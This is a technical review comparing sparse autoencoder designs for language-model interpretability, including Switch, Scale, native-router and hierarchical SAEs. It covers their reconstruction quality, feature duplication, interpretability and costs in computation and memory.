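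Fedus and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 balanced the load without interfering with their language model. That weight doesn't suit an autoencoder, because its reconstruction error has a different scale. Mudide and colleagues wanted balance mainly to avoid wasted computation, but found that it also improved reconstruction.

### More latents for the same computation

Mudide and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small for 100,000 steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 820 million tokens. They used no extra loss to prevent dead latents, but warn that larger language models may need one. Their baselines were a TopK autoencoder, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and a Gated SAE. The gate in a Gated SAE only separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires, and does not involve parent and child latents.

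In the first comparison, every model used about the same computation per activation. The baselines had 24,576 latents, while the Switch SAEs had two, four or eight experts with 24,576 latents each, or up to 196,608 in total. The Switch SAEs beat all three baselines in reconstruction error and in cross-entropy loss recovered, and they improved as the number of experts grew. They needed fewer than 20,000 training steps to match the reconstruction error that the TopK autoencoder reached after 100,000.

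The Switch SAEs have more latents, and Gao and colleagues caution against comparing reconstruction errors between dictionaries of different widths, because a wider dictionary has more ways to describe each activation. But a Switch SAE can use only one expert at a time, which severely limits this advantage. The table gives the number of different sets of 32 active latents each model can choose from, in bits (349 bits means $2^{349}$ sets).

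| Model | Total latents | Latents computed per activation | Possible sets of 32 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 24,576 | 24,576 | 349 bits |
| Switch, 8 experts, equal computation | 196,608 | 24,576 | 352 bits |
| TopK with the same total | 196,608 | 196,608 | 445 bits |
| Switch, 16 experts, equal width | 24,576 | 1,536 | 225 bits |

The eight-expert model uses only three more bits than the TopK baseline, which it needs to identify the expert. Its better reconstruction must therefore come largely from fitting dictionaries to different parts of the data, which is the purpose of routing.

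The equal computation was calculated rather than measured. A commenter on the LessWrong post where Mudide and colleagues first presented the design noticed that the released code seemed to run every expert's encoder and then discard all but one of the results. The commenter thought the findings about quality would hold with a proper implementation, but the training runs probably didn't achieve the computational savings shown in the graphs.

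### Fewer computations for the same width

In the second comparison, every model has 24,576 latents in total. The Switch SAEs divide them among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts, so each expert has from 1,536 down to 192 latents. All four did worse than the TopK autoencoder on both measures. This may be because routing restricts which latents can be active together. With 16 experts, all 32 active latents have to come from the same sixteenth of the dictionary, which allows far fewer combinations (last row of the table).

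Despite this drop in quality, the Switch SAE compared well with the other baselines. The 16-expert model beat the Gated SAE on both measures with about a sixteenth of the computation, and the 64-expert model beat the ReLU autoencoder on both. Even with 128 experts, the Switch SAE recovered more cross-entropy loss than the ReLU autoencoder, although TopK has little effect when it selects from only 192 latents. Since TopK was already the better design, these results mainly show how much quality a builder gives up for a large saving in computation.

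The gap was smallest when few latents were active. Mudide and colleagues suggest that the latents most useful for an activation tend to belong to the same expert. One expert may cover an activation's main topic but is less likely to cover its minor features.

Mudide and colleagues got weaker results when they trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention and feed-forward (MLP) components, so the success at equal computation may not extend to every part of a model where researchers use sparse autoencoders.

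An independent test gave a less favourable result on the residual stream as well. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also used layer 8 of GPT-2 and matched the computation, but with much smaller dictionaries. The Switch SAE had 32 experts with 768 latents each, and the TopK autoencoder had 768 latents in total. Despite having 32 times as many latents, the Switch SAE did not beat the TopK autoencoder in reconstruction error. It fell further behind on a set of biomedical questions, particularly with 32 or more active latents.

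The two studies can both be right. In Mudide and colleagues' first comparison, each expert was as wide as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In Xu and colleagues' test, each expert had only as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which leaves little room for specialized features once the expert has learned the general ones. Xu and colleagues also report that training their own single-expert models was unstable, and they used the Switch SAE as a baseline for their own method, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Together, the results suggest that routing to one expert helps when the experts are few and wide.

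### Copies of the same feature

Some features occur in texts on almost any topic. Suppose one expert handles texts about dogs and another texts about royalty. Both kinds of text contain quotations, so each expert has to learn its own "inside quotation marks" latent, whereas a TopK autoencoder needs only one.

Layer 8 of GPT-2 small has features of this kind. Gao and colleagues found the same latents among the most frequently active in several autoencoders for that layer. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more as a text goes on, and another is active on about 20% and fires most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates. Unless the router separates inputs by such a feature, nearly every expert will need a copy of it.

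Mudide and colleagues measured the duplication by counting decoder vectors that had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary. Between 5 and 10% of the vectors in their Switch SAEs had one, while none in the TopK autoencoder did. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, this would be about 1,200 to 2,500 vectors. If each duplicated feature had a copy in all 16 experts, these vectors would represent only about 80 to 150 distinct features.

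Copies waste up to 10% of the dictionary, which probably explains little of the loss at equal width. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how reconstruction error depends on width. At $k = 32$ on GPT-4, the part of the error that width can reduce is proportional to the number of latents raised to the power $-0.16$. With 10% fewer latents, that part would rise by less than 2%. This estimate is rough because it comes from a different language model, but it suggests that restricting each activation to one expert's latents contributes more to the loss than the copies do.

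Counting near-copies can also miss some of the duplication. The "inside quotation marks" latent in the dog expert may pick up some of the "dog" direction, since most texts it sees are about dogs, and its counterpart may pick up some of the "royalty" direction. If each latent mixes one part of the shared direction with 0.6 parts of its own topic direction, and all these directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two latents is only 0.74. A search for nearly identical vectors wouldn't pair them, even though both detect text inside quotation marks. Xu and colleagues, for example, count a latent as redundant only if its similarity to another exceeds 0.9.

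Duplication matters more when experts have fewer latents. If every expert needed 200 general features, these would fill 26% of an expert with 768 latents but less than 1% of one with 24,576. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result in their test to redundancy, which is plausible for small experts. Later designs change the routing. Xu and colleagues use several experts at once, while *The Router Already Knows* (2026) reuses a router that the language model already has.

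### Whether the latents are readable

Mudide and colleagues also checked whether routing makes individual latents harder to understand. They used automated interpretability scoring, with a judge that saw texts on which a latent fires at different strengths and texts on which it doesn't fire. The Switch SAE's latents scored about as interpretable as those of the other autoencoders.

The test scores each latent separately, so it can't detect duplication. Sixteen clean copies of an "inside quotation marks" latent would all score well. The test can also miss inaccurate descriptions that result from routing. A copy in the dog expert fires only on quotations in texts sent to that expert, but its description would probably read "text inside quotation marks", which is wrong for every quotation in a text about royalty. A judge would notice the mistake only if the non-activating texts included quotations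 sent to other experts, and randomly chosen texts rarely do.

To a reader, this looks like feature absorption, but it happens because the router has switched off the whole dictionary that contains the latent. To find every quotation, someone would have to identify the latent's copies in all the experts and combine them.

Xu and colleagues are more critical of single-expert routing. They describe a latent that fired strongly on both "travel" and "boxer", and their method scored higher than the Switch SAE on automated interpretability at every level of activation strength. Their comparison used the small experts described above, so part of the difference may come from having too few latents for the number of features.

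### Why an expert is not a parent

A latent in a Switch SAE can fire only if the router chooses its expert, just as a child in an H-SAE can fire only if its parent does. If an expert counted as a parent, its activation coverage would be 100% by construction. The resemblance is closest to an H-SAE that keeps only one parent per input. Leaving out the small subspaces, the two reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}_{\text{H-SAE}} = z_j\, d_j + \mathrm{SAE}^{j}(x), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{Switch}} = p_j(x)\, E_j(x)$$

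where the offset is zero. The Switch SAE has no counterpart to $z_j d_j$, the parent's own contribution. The router has a vector for each expert that works much like an encoder vector, as Mudide and colleagues point out, but there is no decoder vector to go with it. Nothing in the model therefore states what the inputs of an expert have in common. If they were all about dogs, the expert would have to represent "dog" with one of its ordinary latents or mix the direction into several of them. Neither the architecture nor the loss marks such a latent as standing above the rest.

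Concepts can also occur together, as dogs and royalty do in a text about a queen's corgis. An H-SAE with two or more active parents can represent both concepts, but a router has to send the text to one expert. In the toy model in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, the copy with the lowest loss used one expert for inputs with only the first feature, another for inputs with only the second, and the third for inputs with both. If the two features were "dog" and "royalty", texts about dogs would be split between two experts, and no expert would correspond to "dog".

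The load-balancing loss makes experts even less likely to correspond to individual concepts. It pushes the router to use all experts equally, so each expert receives about an eighth of all tokens when there are eight experts and about 0.8% when there are 128. Concepts vary widely in how often they occur, so a rare one such as "dog" would have to share its expert with many others, and a very common one would have to be split across several experts.

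It is less clear what the experts do specialize in. Xu and colleagues ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through a single-expert model and found them spread evenly over the experts, which they take as a failure to specialize. The even spread shows that the router didn't separate inputs by this grammatical feature. But past-tense verbs occur in texts on every subject, so a router that sorted by topic would also spread them evenly.

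An expert is therefore best understood as a region in a partition of the inputs. Within each region, the dictionary is an ordinary flat TopK autoencoder, so "corgi" can absorb "dog" as easily as in any other flat TopK autoencoder. Mudide and colleagues suggest hierarchical routers as future work, partly because they might help explain feature splitting. Such routers would divide each region into smaller ones, but the resulting tree would still have no latents at its branching points. Turning an expert into a parent would require giving the router decoder vectors, allowing several experts to be active at once, and no longer forcing the experts to be used equally. The result would be close to an H-SAE with full-width children.

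## Using several experts at once or the model's own router

Xu and colleagues designed the Scale SAE to replace the Switch SAE. It sends each activation to several experts, so a text about a queen's corgis can use one expert for royalty and another for dogs. An "inside quotation marks" latent no longer needs a copy in every expert, because the router can select the expert that contains it along with any others the text needs.

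### Selecting latents across experts

The router gives every expert a probability, as in the Switch SAE, but keeps the $e$ most probable experts instead of one. Let $f_{ij}$ be the value that expert $i$'s encoder computes for its latent $j$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of chosen experts. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, W_i^{\mathrm{dec}} z_i, \qquad z_{ij} = \begin{cases} f_{ij} & \text{if } f_{ij} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } \mathcal{T} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

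TopK compares the latents of all the chosen experts at once. With $k = 32$ and two experts, one might supply 30 active latents and the other only two.

TopK selects latents before their values are multiplied by the router's probabilities, so it can drop a latent that would contribute more than one it keeps. Suppose the dog expert has a probability of 0.6 and two latents with values of 1.0 and 0.5, while the royalty expert has a probability of 0.3 and one latent with a value of 0.9. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps the values 1.0 and 0.9, which contribute 0.60 and 0.27 to the reconstruction. It drops the dog expert's second latent, which would have contributed 0.30. Multiplying by the probabilities before TopK would avoid this.

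### Feature scaling

Xu and colleagues also modify the encoder. For each expert they compute the average of its encoder vectors, $\bar{w}_i$, and enlarge each vector's deviation from that average:

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = \bar{w}_i + (1 + \omega)(w_{ij} - \bar{w}_i)$$

The model learns $\omega$ during training. It ended up positive, and it was larger in models with more active experts.

The scaling makes an expert's latents less alike. If two encoder vectors are $(1,\ 0.5)$ and $(1,\ -0.5)$, their average is $(1,\ 0)$ and their cosine similarity is 0.6. With $\omega = 0.5$ they become $(1,\ 0.75)$ and $(1,\ -0.75)$, and the similarity drops to 0.28.

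But ordinary training could also enlarge the deviations, so the scaling can only change how training proceeds, not what the encoder can represent. The formula suggests why the scaling might matter more with several experts. The average vector adds the same amount, $\bar{w}_i \cdot x$, to every latent in its expert, so it doesn't affect which latents are selected within that expert. When several experts share one TopK, however, an expert for which this amount is large can displace the others' latents. Larger deviations weaken that advantage. This would fit the growth of $\omega$ with the number of active experts, though Xu and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

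### Results against one-expert routing

The Scale SAEs were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. Each had 24,576 latents and computed 768 of them for each activation, using two of 64 experts, four of 128, or eight of 256. The Switch SAE and TopK baselines described earlier also computed 768 latents, as did a Gated SAE. These counts exclude the router, which adds 256 dot products to the 768 in the version with 256 experts.

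On web text, the Scale SAE's reconstruction error was 37% lower than the best baseline's at an L0 of 32, 42% lower at 64 and 43% lower at 128. It was lower than the Switch SAE's by at least as much. The paper's abstract reports a smaller reduction, 24% compared with earlier routed autoencoders. The experiments section doesn't explain this figure, which may be an average that includes lower values of L0.

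These are large gains over weak baselines, since 768 latents leave little room for specialized features. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the Scale SAE with a flat autoencoder of 24,576 latents, which would have shown how much routing reduces quality. The advantage also shrank on recovered cross-entropy loss, a measure closer to the language model's behaviour. On biomedical questions, the Scale SAE recovered about as much loss as the small TopK autoencoder, slightly less when at most four latents were active and more when at least eight were.

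The drop in error more likely comes from less duplication and more stable training, since the extra freedom to combine latents doesn't explain it either. At an L0 of 32, the Switch SAE can choose among about $2^{193}$ sets of active latents, and the Scale SAE with two experts among about $2^{199}$, a difference of only six bits.

The evidence on duplication favours several experts, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Xu and colleagues found far fewer redundant latents with two or more active experts than with one, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. At an L0 of 16, feature scaling more than halved the remaining share of redundant latents. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors. If they compared encoder vectors, scaling would reduce the count arithmetically, as in the example above, whether or not the latents came to represent different things.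 The abstract claims a 99% reduction in redundancy, but the experiments don't show where this number comes from.

A second measure, the number of active latents two verbs share, is harder still to interpret. Feature scaling lowered this overlap by about 6% on average in the multi-expert models, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of diversity. But the single-expert model had low overlap from the start, and they attribute this to redundancy, because similar words activated different copies of the same feature. Both explanations are possible, so overlap alone can't show which model has the better dictionary.

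The Scale SAE scored higher on interpretability than all the baselines, but Xu and colleagues present the scores only as a graph. Their detailed example is more informative. For the word "apples" in a sentence about loving apples and hating oranges, the model used eight experts. One expert supplied latents for plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits, which mixes grammar with meaning. Another supplied two duplicate latents for Apple, the company, which are wrong for the sentence. The model cannot represent that "fruits" might belong beneath "plants".

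### Which part helps more

Models with two or more active experts had much lower errors than those with one, and differed little from one another. Because the single-expert runs were unstable, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the second expert itself and how much from stable training. Narrow experts alone may not explain the instability, since Mudide and colleagues successfully trained models with one active expert and as few as 192 latents per expert.

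Models with 16 active experts did worse than those with fewer at some settings, apparently those with very few active latents. This makes sense because at an L0 of 2, at least 14 of the 16 experts contribute nothing. Feature scaling removed most of this deficit, lowering the 16-expert models' error by 10.9% on average and raising their loss recovered by 1.75%. It also helped in nearly all the other settings. A builder could therefore start with two experts and no feature scaling, then add scaling if more experts are needed.

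The model with one active expert spread 1,500 past-tense verbs evenly over its experts, but when several were active, a few experts handled most of the verbs. One expert can then respond to a verb's grammar while another responds to the topic of the text. Keeping the same expert active on every input would be a simpler way to share common features, and some language models do something similar in their own layers.

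### Borrowing the language model's router

In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router chooses which experts process each token. *The Router Already Knows* examines whether an autoencoder can reuse that choice instead of learning its own. The experiment used the fifteenth of 30 blocks in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The router in that block picks eight of 128 experts for each token, and the block adds up their weighted outputs. The experiment excluded a further expert that processes every token.

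The NR-SAE (for native router) gives each of the 128 experts its own dictionary of 512 latents. When the frozen router picks expert $i$, only that expert's dictionary processes its data:

$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_i u_i + b_i)\big)$$

Here $E_i$ and $D_i$ are the dictionary's encoder and decoder, $b_i$ is an offset, and $\hat{y}_i$ approximates the expert's output $y_i$. Each dictionary keeps up to four latents, so a token has at most 32 active latents out of 4,096 computed and 65,536 stored.

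The input $u_i$ depends on where the dictionary sits. In the reconstructive placement, $u_i$ is the expert's output $y_i$, and the dictionary is an ordinary autoencoder for that output. In the predictive placement, $u_i$ is the input that all eight experts share, and the dictionary, called a transcoder, predicts its expert's output from it. Prediction is harder because the dictionary must approximate the expert's computation rather than compress its result.

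### Controls for width, capacity and identity

An NR-SAE could do well merely because it stores many latents, or because any division of the dictionary helps. To check this, the researchers trained three controls, all with the same limit of 32 active latents. Two choose a dictionary by the router's ranking of the expert for that token, so the top-ranked expert always uses dictionary 1, whichever expert it is. The third keeps the NR-SAE's architecture but reshuffles the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every text sequence. The last two columns give the share of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs that each model explains.

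| Model | Latents stored | Latents computed per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide dictionaries by rank | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow dictionaries by rank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled identity | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The NR-SAE beats the wide control, which stores the same number of latents, so width doesn't explain its lead. It also beats the narrow control, which computes the same number of latents per token. The shuffled-identity result shows that dividing the dictionary helps only if each part belongs to the same expert throughout training. The smallest of the six margins is 0.038 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.040), and the worst of three NR-SAE runs always beat the best run of each control.

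The poor result for prediction with shuffled identity, 0.118, was almost guaranteed. All eight dictionaries receive the same input in this placement, so after shuffling, nothing indicates which expert a dictionary should predict.

The experts' structure may explain part of the lead more simply. Each expert multiplies 704 internal values by a fixed matrix to produce its output, so the output always lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, out of 2,816 available. An NR-SAE dictionary has to cover only its own expert's subspace, while a rank-based dictionary has to cover those of many experts. The researchers acknowledge this but haven't measured how much of the lead it explains.

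They also name two missing comparisons. One would use the expert's four most important internal neurons instead of four learned latents. This is a serious alternative because Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than those in ordinary feed-forward layers. The other would train a new router over the same 128 dictionaries. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the model's own router is useful, but not that it is better than a newly trained one.

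The test also used only ten million tokens, little more than 1% of what Mudide and colleagues used, and the wide control might catch up with longer training. The researchers had consulted the evaluation text while developing the activation rule, and they already knew the NR-SAE's results when they trained the controls. Both could have favoured the NR-SAE. Finally, the scores treat each expert's output separately, but the language model uses only their sum. Nobody has checked how well the model would predict text with the reconstructed sum, or whether the latents are interpretable.

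### Fewer calculations but no faster training

The NR-SAE computes a sixteenth as many latent values per token as the wide control, but training it took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much chip time for reconstruction and 1.10 to 1.16 times as much for prediction.

The saving applies only to the encoder. Both models store 65,536 latents and decode up to 32 of them, and the optimizer updates all their parameters at every step. The NR-SAE must also sort the inputs among 128 dictionaries. A training batch contains 16,384 tokens, so each dictionary receives about 1,000 inputs on average, and chips usually handle many small matrix multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones. The researchers suspect these causes but didn't finish measuring them. They propose a specialized implementation that combines the steps, which might turn the saving into a speedup.

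### What the borrowed experts have in common

A dictionary for each expert works best if most features each belong to a single expert. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *SAE Interprets MoE*, by training flat TopK autoencoders on the summed expert outputs rather than on each expert separately. The autoencoders had about a million latents and were trained at three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also uses eight of 128 experts per token. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum, a latent's value before TopK splits exactly into one contribution from each active expert, plus an offset. They averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions and called an expert dominant for a latent if its share was at least 20%.

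Between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two. This supports using the borrowed router, though the 20% threshold for dominance is low, since the other 80% can come from elsewhere. The borrowed router may also cause duplication, because 23% to 36% of latents had two dominant experts. If an NR-SAE needed a latent for each of these features in both experts' dictionaries, it would contain more duplication than Mudide and colleagues found in the Switch SAE.

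The features of one expert needn't share a topic. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 latents that best predicted whether a router would pick a given expert and grouped them by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, these latents fell into 11.3 groups on average, where a single topic would give one group and random assignment about 16.6. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. Zhuo and colleagues found more coherent experts, including one for Java and another for front-end web code, but they studied a different model and examined experts' outputs rather than what triggers them.

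If Lasy and colleagues are right, an expert's dictionary could contain features for corgis, tax law and closing brackets. Such a dictionary might reconstruct the expert well, but it would not be a branch of a concept tree. Knowing which expert was chosen can still be informative even if its features share no topic. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, found that a router's weights become geometrically coupled with those of its experts, which may partly explain why reusing the router's choice is useful.

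### Choosing between the routers

A router that picks one expert suits features that fall into a few large groups with little mixing between them. Mudide and colleagues say that no perfect split exists, so the experts should be few, and each should be wide enough to hold its own copies of common features. Where that is practical, picking one expert is the simplest design and has the best evidence of gains for equal computation.

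Activating several experts assumes instead that features come in groups that combine, such as a topic with a grammatical role. This is more realistic for text, and it becomes more useful as the experts get smaller. The evidence so far comes from one layer of GPT-2, so comparing two active experts with one, at the same number of computed latents, would be sensible before adding more.

Using the language model's own router assumes that the way it divides inputs among experts also groups features well. This avoids training a separate router and balancing its load, but it works only for mixture-of-experts models, and the evidence covers only the outputs of their experts. It best suits someone studying what each expert contributes. There is less reason to expect one layer's router to divide features usefully in the residual stream, where the outputs of several layers are already mixed.

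The router in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) weights activations from several layers and passes them to one shared autoencoder, so it doesn't divide the dictionary. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) approximate a feed-forward layer with many linear experts, only a few of which run on each token. Each unit to interpret is then a whole linear map rather than a single direction.

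*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into the language model itself, with 768 experts per layer that each write to a single entry of the layer's output. On a test of how specifically a description fits, these entries scored 0.523, against 0.489 for the latents of a TopK autoencoder trained on an ordinary model. But the language model had a higher prediction loss, at 2.417, compared with 2.22 for a standard mixture-of-experts model that used slightly more computation.

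## Counting computation, memory and training time

The H-SAE adds many latents with very little extra computation but has to store them all, while the Switch SAE reduces computation but not storage. To compare computation and storage across the designs, this example uses activations with 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and $k = 32$. For the H-SAE, the 16,384 latents are the parents.

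### One example for every design

A flat TopK autoencoder takes the dot product of the activation with every encoder vector, which needs $2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 = 37{,}748{,}736$ multiplications per token. The decoder adds up only 32 vectors, which takes another $32 \times 2{,}304 = 73{,}728$. The encoder and decoder each contain about 37.7 million weights, so the model has about 75.5 million parameters.

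Training needs several times as much memory as storing the parameters. Adam, the optimizer used for the H-SAE, Switch SAE and Tree SAE, keeps two running averages for each parameter. With the parameter itself and its gradient, that makes four numbers per parameter, or 16 bytes at four bytes each.

The figures in the table are calculated from the published equations, not measured, on the assumption that the decoder skips inactive latents. They exclude offsets and thresholds, which are tiny by comparison. The feature-forest SAE has 32 active latents in each of its four dictionaries.

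| Design | Latents stored | Encoding (million multiplications per token) | Decoding (million multiplications per token) | Parameters (millions) | Training memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 16,384 | 37.75 | 0.07 | 75.5 | 1.2 GB |
| Nested-prefix | 16,384 | 37.75 | 0.07 | 75.5 | 1.2 GB |
| Tree SAE | 16,384 | 37.75 | 0.07 | 75.5 | 1.2 GB |
| Switch SAE, 16 experts | 16,384 | 2.40 | 0.07 | 75.5 | 1.2 GB |
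| Feature-forest SAE | 30,720 | 70.78 | 0.29 | 141.6 | 2.3 GB |
| H-SAE, 16 children per parent | 278,528 | 38.05 | 0.37 | 379.6 | 6.1 GB |
| H-SAE, 64 children per parent | 1,064,960 | 38.35 | 0.66 | 696.3 | 11.1 GB |
| Flat TopK, as many latents as the smaller H-SAE | 278,528 | 641.73 | 0.07 | 1,283.5 | 20.5 GB |

### The H-SAE's cost formula

Muchane and colleagues give the cost of running an H-SAE as a sum of terms for its separate steps. Written as a count of multiplications, with one active child per parent, it becomes

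$$m_{\mathrm{top}}\,d \;+\; 2ksd \;+\; k\,m_{\mathrm{low}}\,s \;+\; ks \;+\; kd$$

where $m_{\mathrm{top}}$ is the number of parents, $d$ the size of the activation, $m_{\mathrm{low}}$ the number of children per parent and $s$ the dimension of each child subspace. With 16 children in four dimensions, the terms are:

1. The top-level encoder takes $16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 = 37{,}748{,}736$.
2. Projecting down to the subspaces of the 32 active parents and back up takes $2 \times 32 \times 4 \times 2{,}304 = 589{,}824$.
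3. The child encoders take $32 \times 16 \times 4 = 2{,}048$.
4. The winning children's decoder vectors take $32 \times 4 = 128$.
5. The parents' decoder vectors take $32 \times 2{,}304 = 73{,}728$.

A flat autoencoder also needs the first and last terms, so the hierarchy adds 592,000 multiplications, or about 1.6% of those in the top-level encoder. With 64 children in eight dimensions, it adds 3.2%. A flat encoder for all 278,528 latents of the smaller H-SAE would need 17 times as many multiplications as one for the 16,384 parents. These counts support Muchane and colleagues' claim that the hierarchy adds almost no computation.

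Nearly all the added computation comes from the projections. The children account for only about 2,000 multiplications, so doubling the number of children would hardly change the total.

The H-SAE's hierarchy adds little computation because the gate limits the work to the children of 32 parents. It would add only 3.3% even if every child had a full-width encoder and decoder vector, as in the HiSAE. The subspaces reduce storage from 1.28 billion parameters to 380 million.

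### Cheap to run but expensive to store

Even with the subspaces, the H-SAE stores five times as many parameters as the flat autoencoder. The parents' encoder and decoder vectors account for 75.5 million. Each parent's two projection matrices together contain $2 \times 4 \times 2{,}304 = 18{,}432$ numbers, or 302 million across all parents. The child encoders and decoders add only 2 million. Each parent's subspace takes as much storage as four extra flat latents, and the whole H-SAE takes about as much as a flat autoencoder with 82,000 latents.

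The H-SAE reportedly matched a standard autoencoder using a quarter of the computation, but it probably needed more memory. If the H-SAE had 8,192 parents with 64 children each and the standard autoencoder had 32,768 latents, the H-SAE would have needed about 27% of the multiplications, which is consistent with that claim. But it would have stored 348 million parameters, compared with 151 million for the standard autoencoder.

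Muchane and colleagues argue that training is efficient too, because the memory needed for a gradient step depends on the number of activated parameters rather than the total. This is true for a single token, which uses the child dictionaries of only 32 parents, or 0.2% of all child parameters, but it is misleading for a whole batch. Their batches contain 32,512 activations, each with 32 active parents, so a parent is active about 63 times per batch on average. Rare parents will miss some batches, but a typical batch uses most of the child dictionaries and produces gradients for them. Adam's running averages must also be stored between steps, including those for inactive parents.

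The claim does hold for the intermediate values that training keeps for each token. The top-level encoder produces 16,384 values, and the hierarchy adds only 768. These consist of a short vector, 16 child values and a small reconstruction for each active parent. Over a batch, the top level takes 2.1 GB and the children take 0.1 GB.

The parameters, gradients and running averages take up 8.3 GB for the H-SAE and 3.3 GB for the flat autoencoder with 16,384 latents. A flat autoencoder with as many latents as the whole H-SAE (278,528) would need about 57 GB, roughly seven times as much as the H-SAE. Processing a batch in smaller pieces reduces the memory needed for intermediate values, but not the 6.1 GB for the parameters and optimizer.

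### The Switch SAE, forest and Tree SAE

With 16 experts of 1,024 latents each, the Switch SAE uses $16 \times 2{,}304 = 36{,}864$ multiplications for the router and $1{,}024 \times 2{,}304 = 2{,}359{,}296$ for the chosen expert's encoder. The total is 15.75 times smaller than the flat encoder's. The Switch SAE also produces 1,024 latent values per token instead of 16,384. The number of stored parameters doesn't decrease, since every expert has to be available for the tokens routed to it.

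Mudide and colleagues count slightly differently, estimating the operations in a training step as $6PD$, where $P$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the batch size. A flat autoencoder with $M$ latents has $P = 2Md$, and a Switch SAE with $N$ experts has $P = dN + 2Md/N$. In the example, the Switch SAE therefore needs 15.9 times fewer operations. The formula roughly doubles the operation count for running either model because it treats every decoder vector in the chosen dictionary as active, although a good implementation can skip nearly all of them. This barely changes the ratio because it affects both models in the same way.

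On Gemma 2 2B, the saving comes with only a small loss of reconstruction quality. With 65,536 latents and $k = 64$, an eight-expert Switch SAE explained 95.5% of the variance at layer 12, compared with 96.1% for a flat TopK autoencoder. This test used the same activation size as the example, but only one layer and one training run of each model.

The alternative is to keep the computation equal and let the number of latents grow, which is the setting where the Switch SAE gave its best results. A Switch SAE with 16 experts of 16,384 latents each would store 1.21 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the H-SAE with 16 children per parent, and would have slightly fewer latents.

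The feature-forest SAE needs more computation than its largest dictionary alone because each of its four dictionaries runs its own encoder on every activation. Together they have 30,720 latents, so encoding and storage take 1.875 times as much computation and memory as for the largest dictionary's 16,384. Training the same four autoencoders separately would require the same encoding and storage. For anyone who already wants several sizes, the extra work comes from the constraint loss, the random replacement of parents with their children, and the parent updates.

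Updating the parents adds about 0.1% to the encoders' computation with batches of 1,024 activations. Comparing every latent in the three larger dictionaries with every possible parent takes about 406 billion multiplications, but Luo and colleagues do this only once every 5,000 steps.

A literal implementation of the constraint loss would compute a 2,304-entry mismatch vector for each of the 14,336 possible parents on every token, which would take 135 GB of memory for a batch of 1,024 tokens. Most of these vectors would be zero because neither the parent nor any of its children is active, so a practical implementation has to skip them.

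In the Tree SAE's equations, the encoder computes every latent before the gate sets the children of inactive parents to zero, so the gate saves no computation. The Tree SAE therefore needs the same computation as a flat autoencoder, plus looking up parents and calculating a reconstruction error for each privilege layer. The tree itself adds only one stored number per latent, the index of its parent.

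An implementation could save much of this work by computing layer 1 first and then only the children of active parents. Suppose the 16,384 latents are split as in Cao and colleagues' two-layer model, with 4,096 in layer 1 and 12,288 in layer 2. Each parent then has three children on average. With 26 active parents, the encoder would compute layer 1 and about 78 children. That is about 4,174 latents, or roughly a quarter of the dictionary.

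The real saving would be smaller, because frequently active parents tend to receive more children, and latents attached directly to the root must always run. TopK would also have to choose among the eligible children rather than the whole layer, which can change the output. Four privilege layers would have to run one after another, which chips handle less efficiently than one large multiplication.

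Reallocating children adds little computation. Cao and colleagues' greedy procedure takes on the order of $s_l \log m_l$ steps for a layer with $s_l$ latents and $m_l$ possible parents, or about 150,000 steps for layer 2 of the example. It runs only once every few thousand training steps.

### The overhead of nested prefixes

Nested-prefix training runs the encoder once, and all the prefixes share the resulting latent values. The extra work consists of the partial reconstructions and their gradients. Suppose there are three prefixes and 32 active latents, with 20 in the first prefix, 8 more in the second and 4 more in the third. Computing each prefix's reconstruction from scratch would mean adding up $20 + 28 + 32 = 80$ decoder vectors. Keeping a running sum requires only 32, as in a flat autoencoder. Even computing each one from scratch takes only 184,320 multiplications, or 0.5% of the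 encoder's work.

The overhead is larger if the implementation doesn't skip inactive latents. With prefixes of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, recomputing each reconstruction would then process 26,624 decoder vectors instead of 16,384, an increase of more than 60%.

Bussmann and colleagues call the increase in training time modest and say that it depends on the number of prefixes. An early implementation with ten prefixes per batch took 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary autoencoder, even though it reused work between prefixes. That version was trained on a small language model and didn't use TopK, so the figure may not apply to the example. Still, it shows that a method that adds almost no computation in theory can take 50% longer to train in practice.

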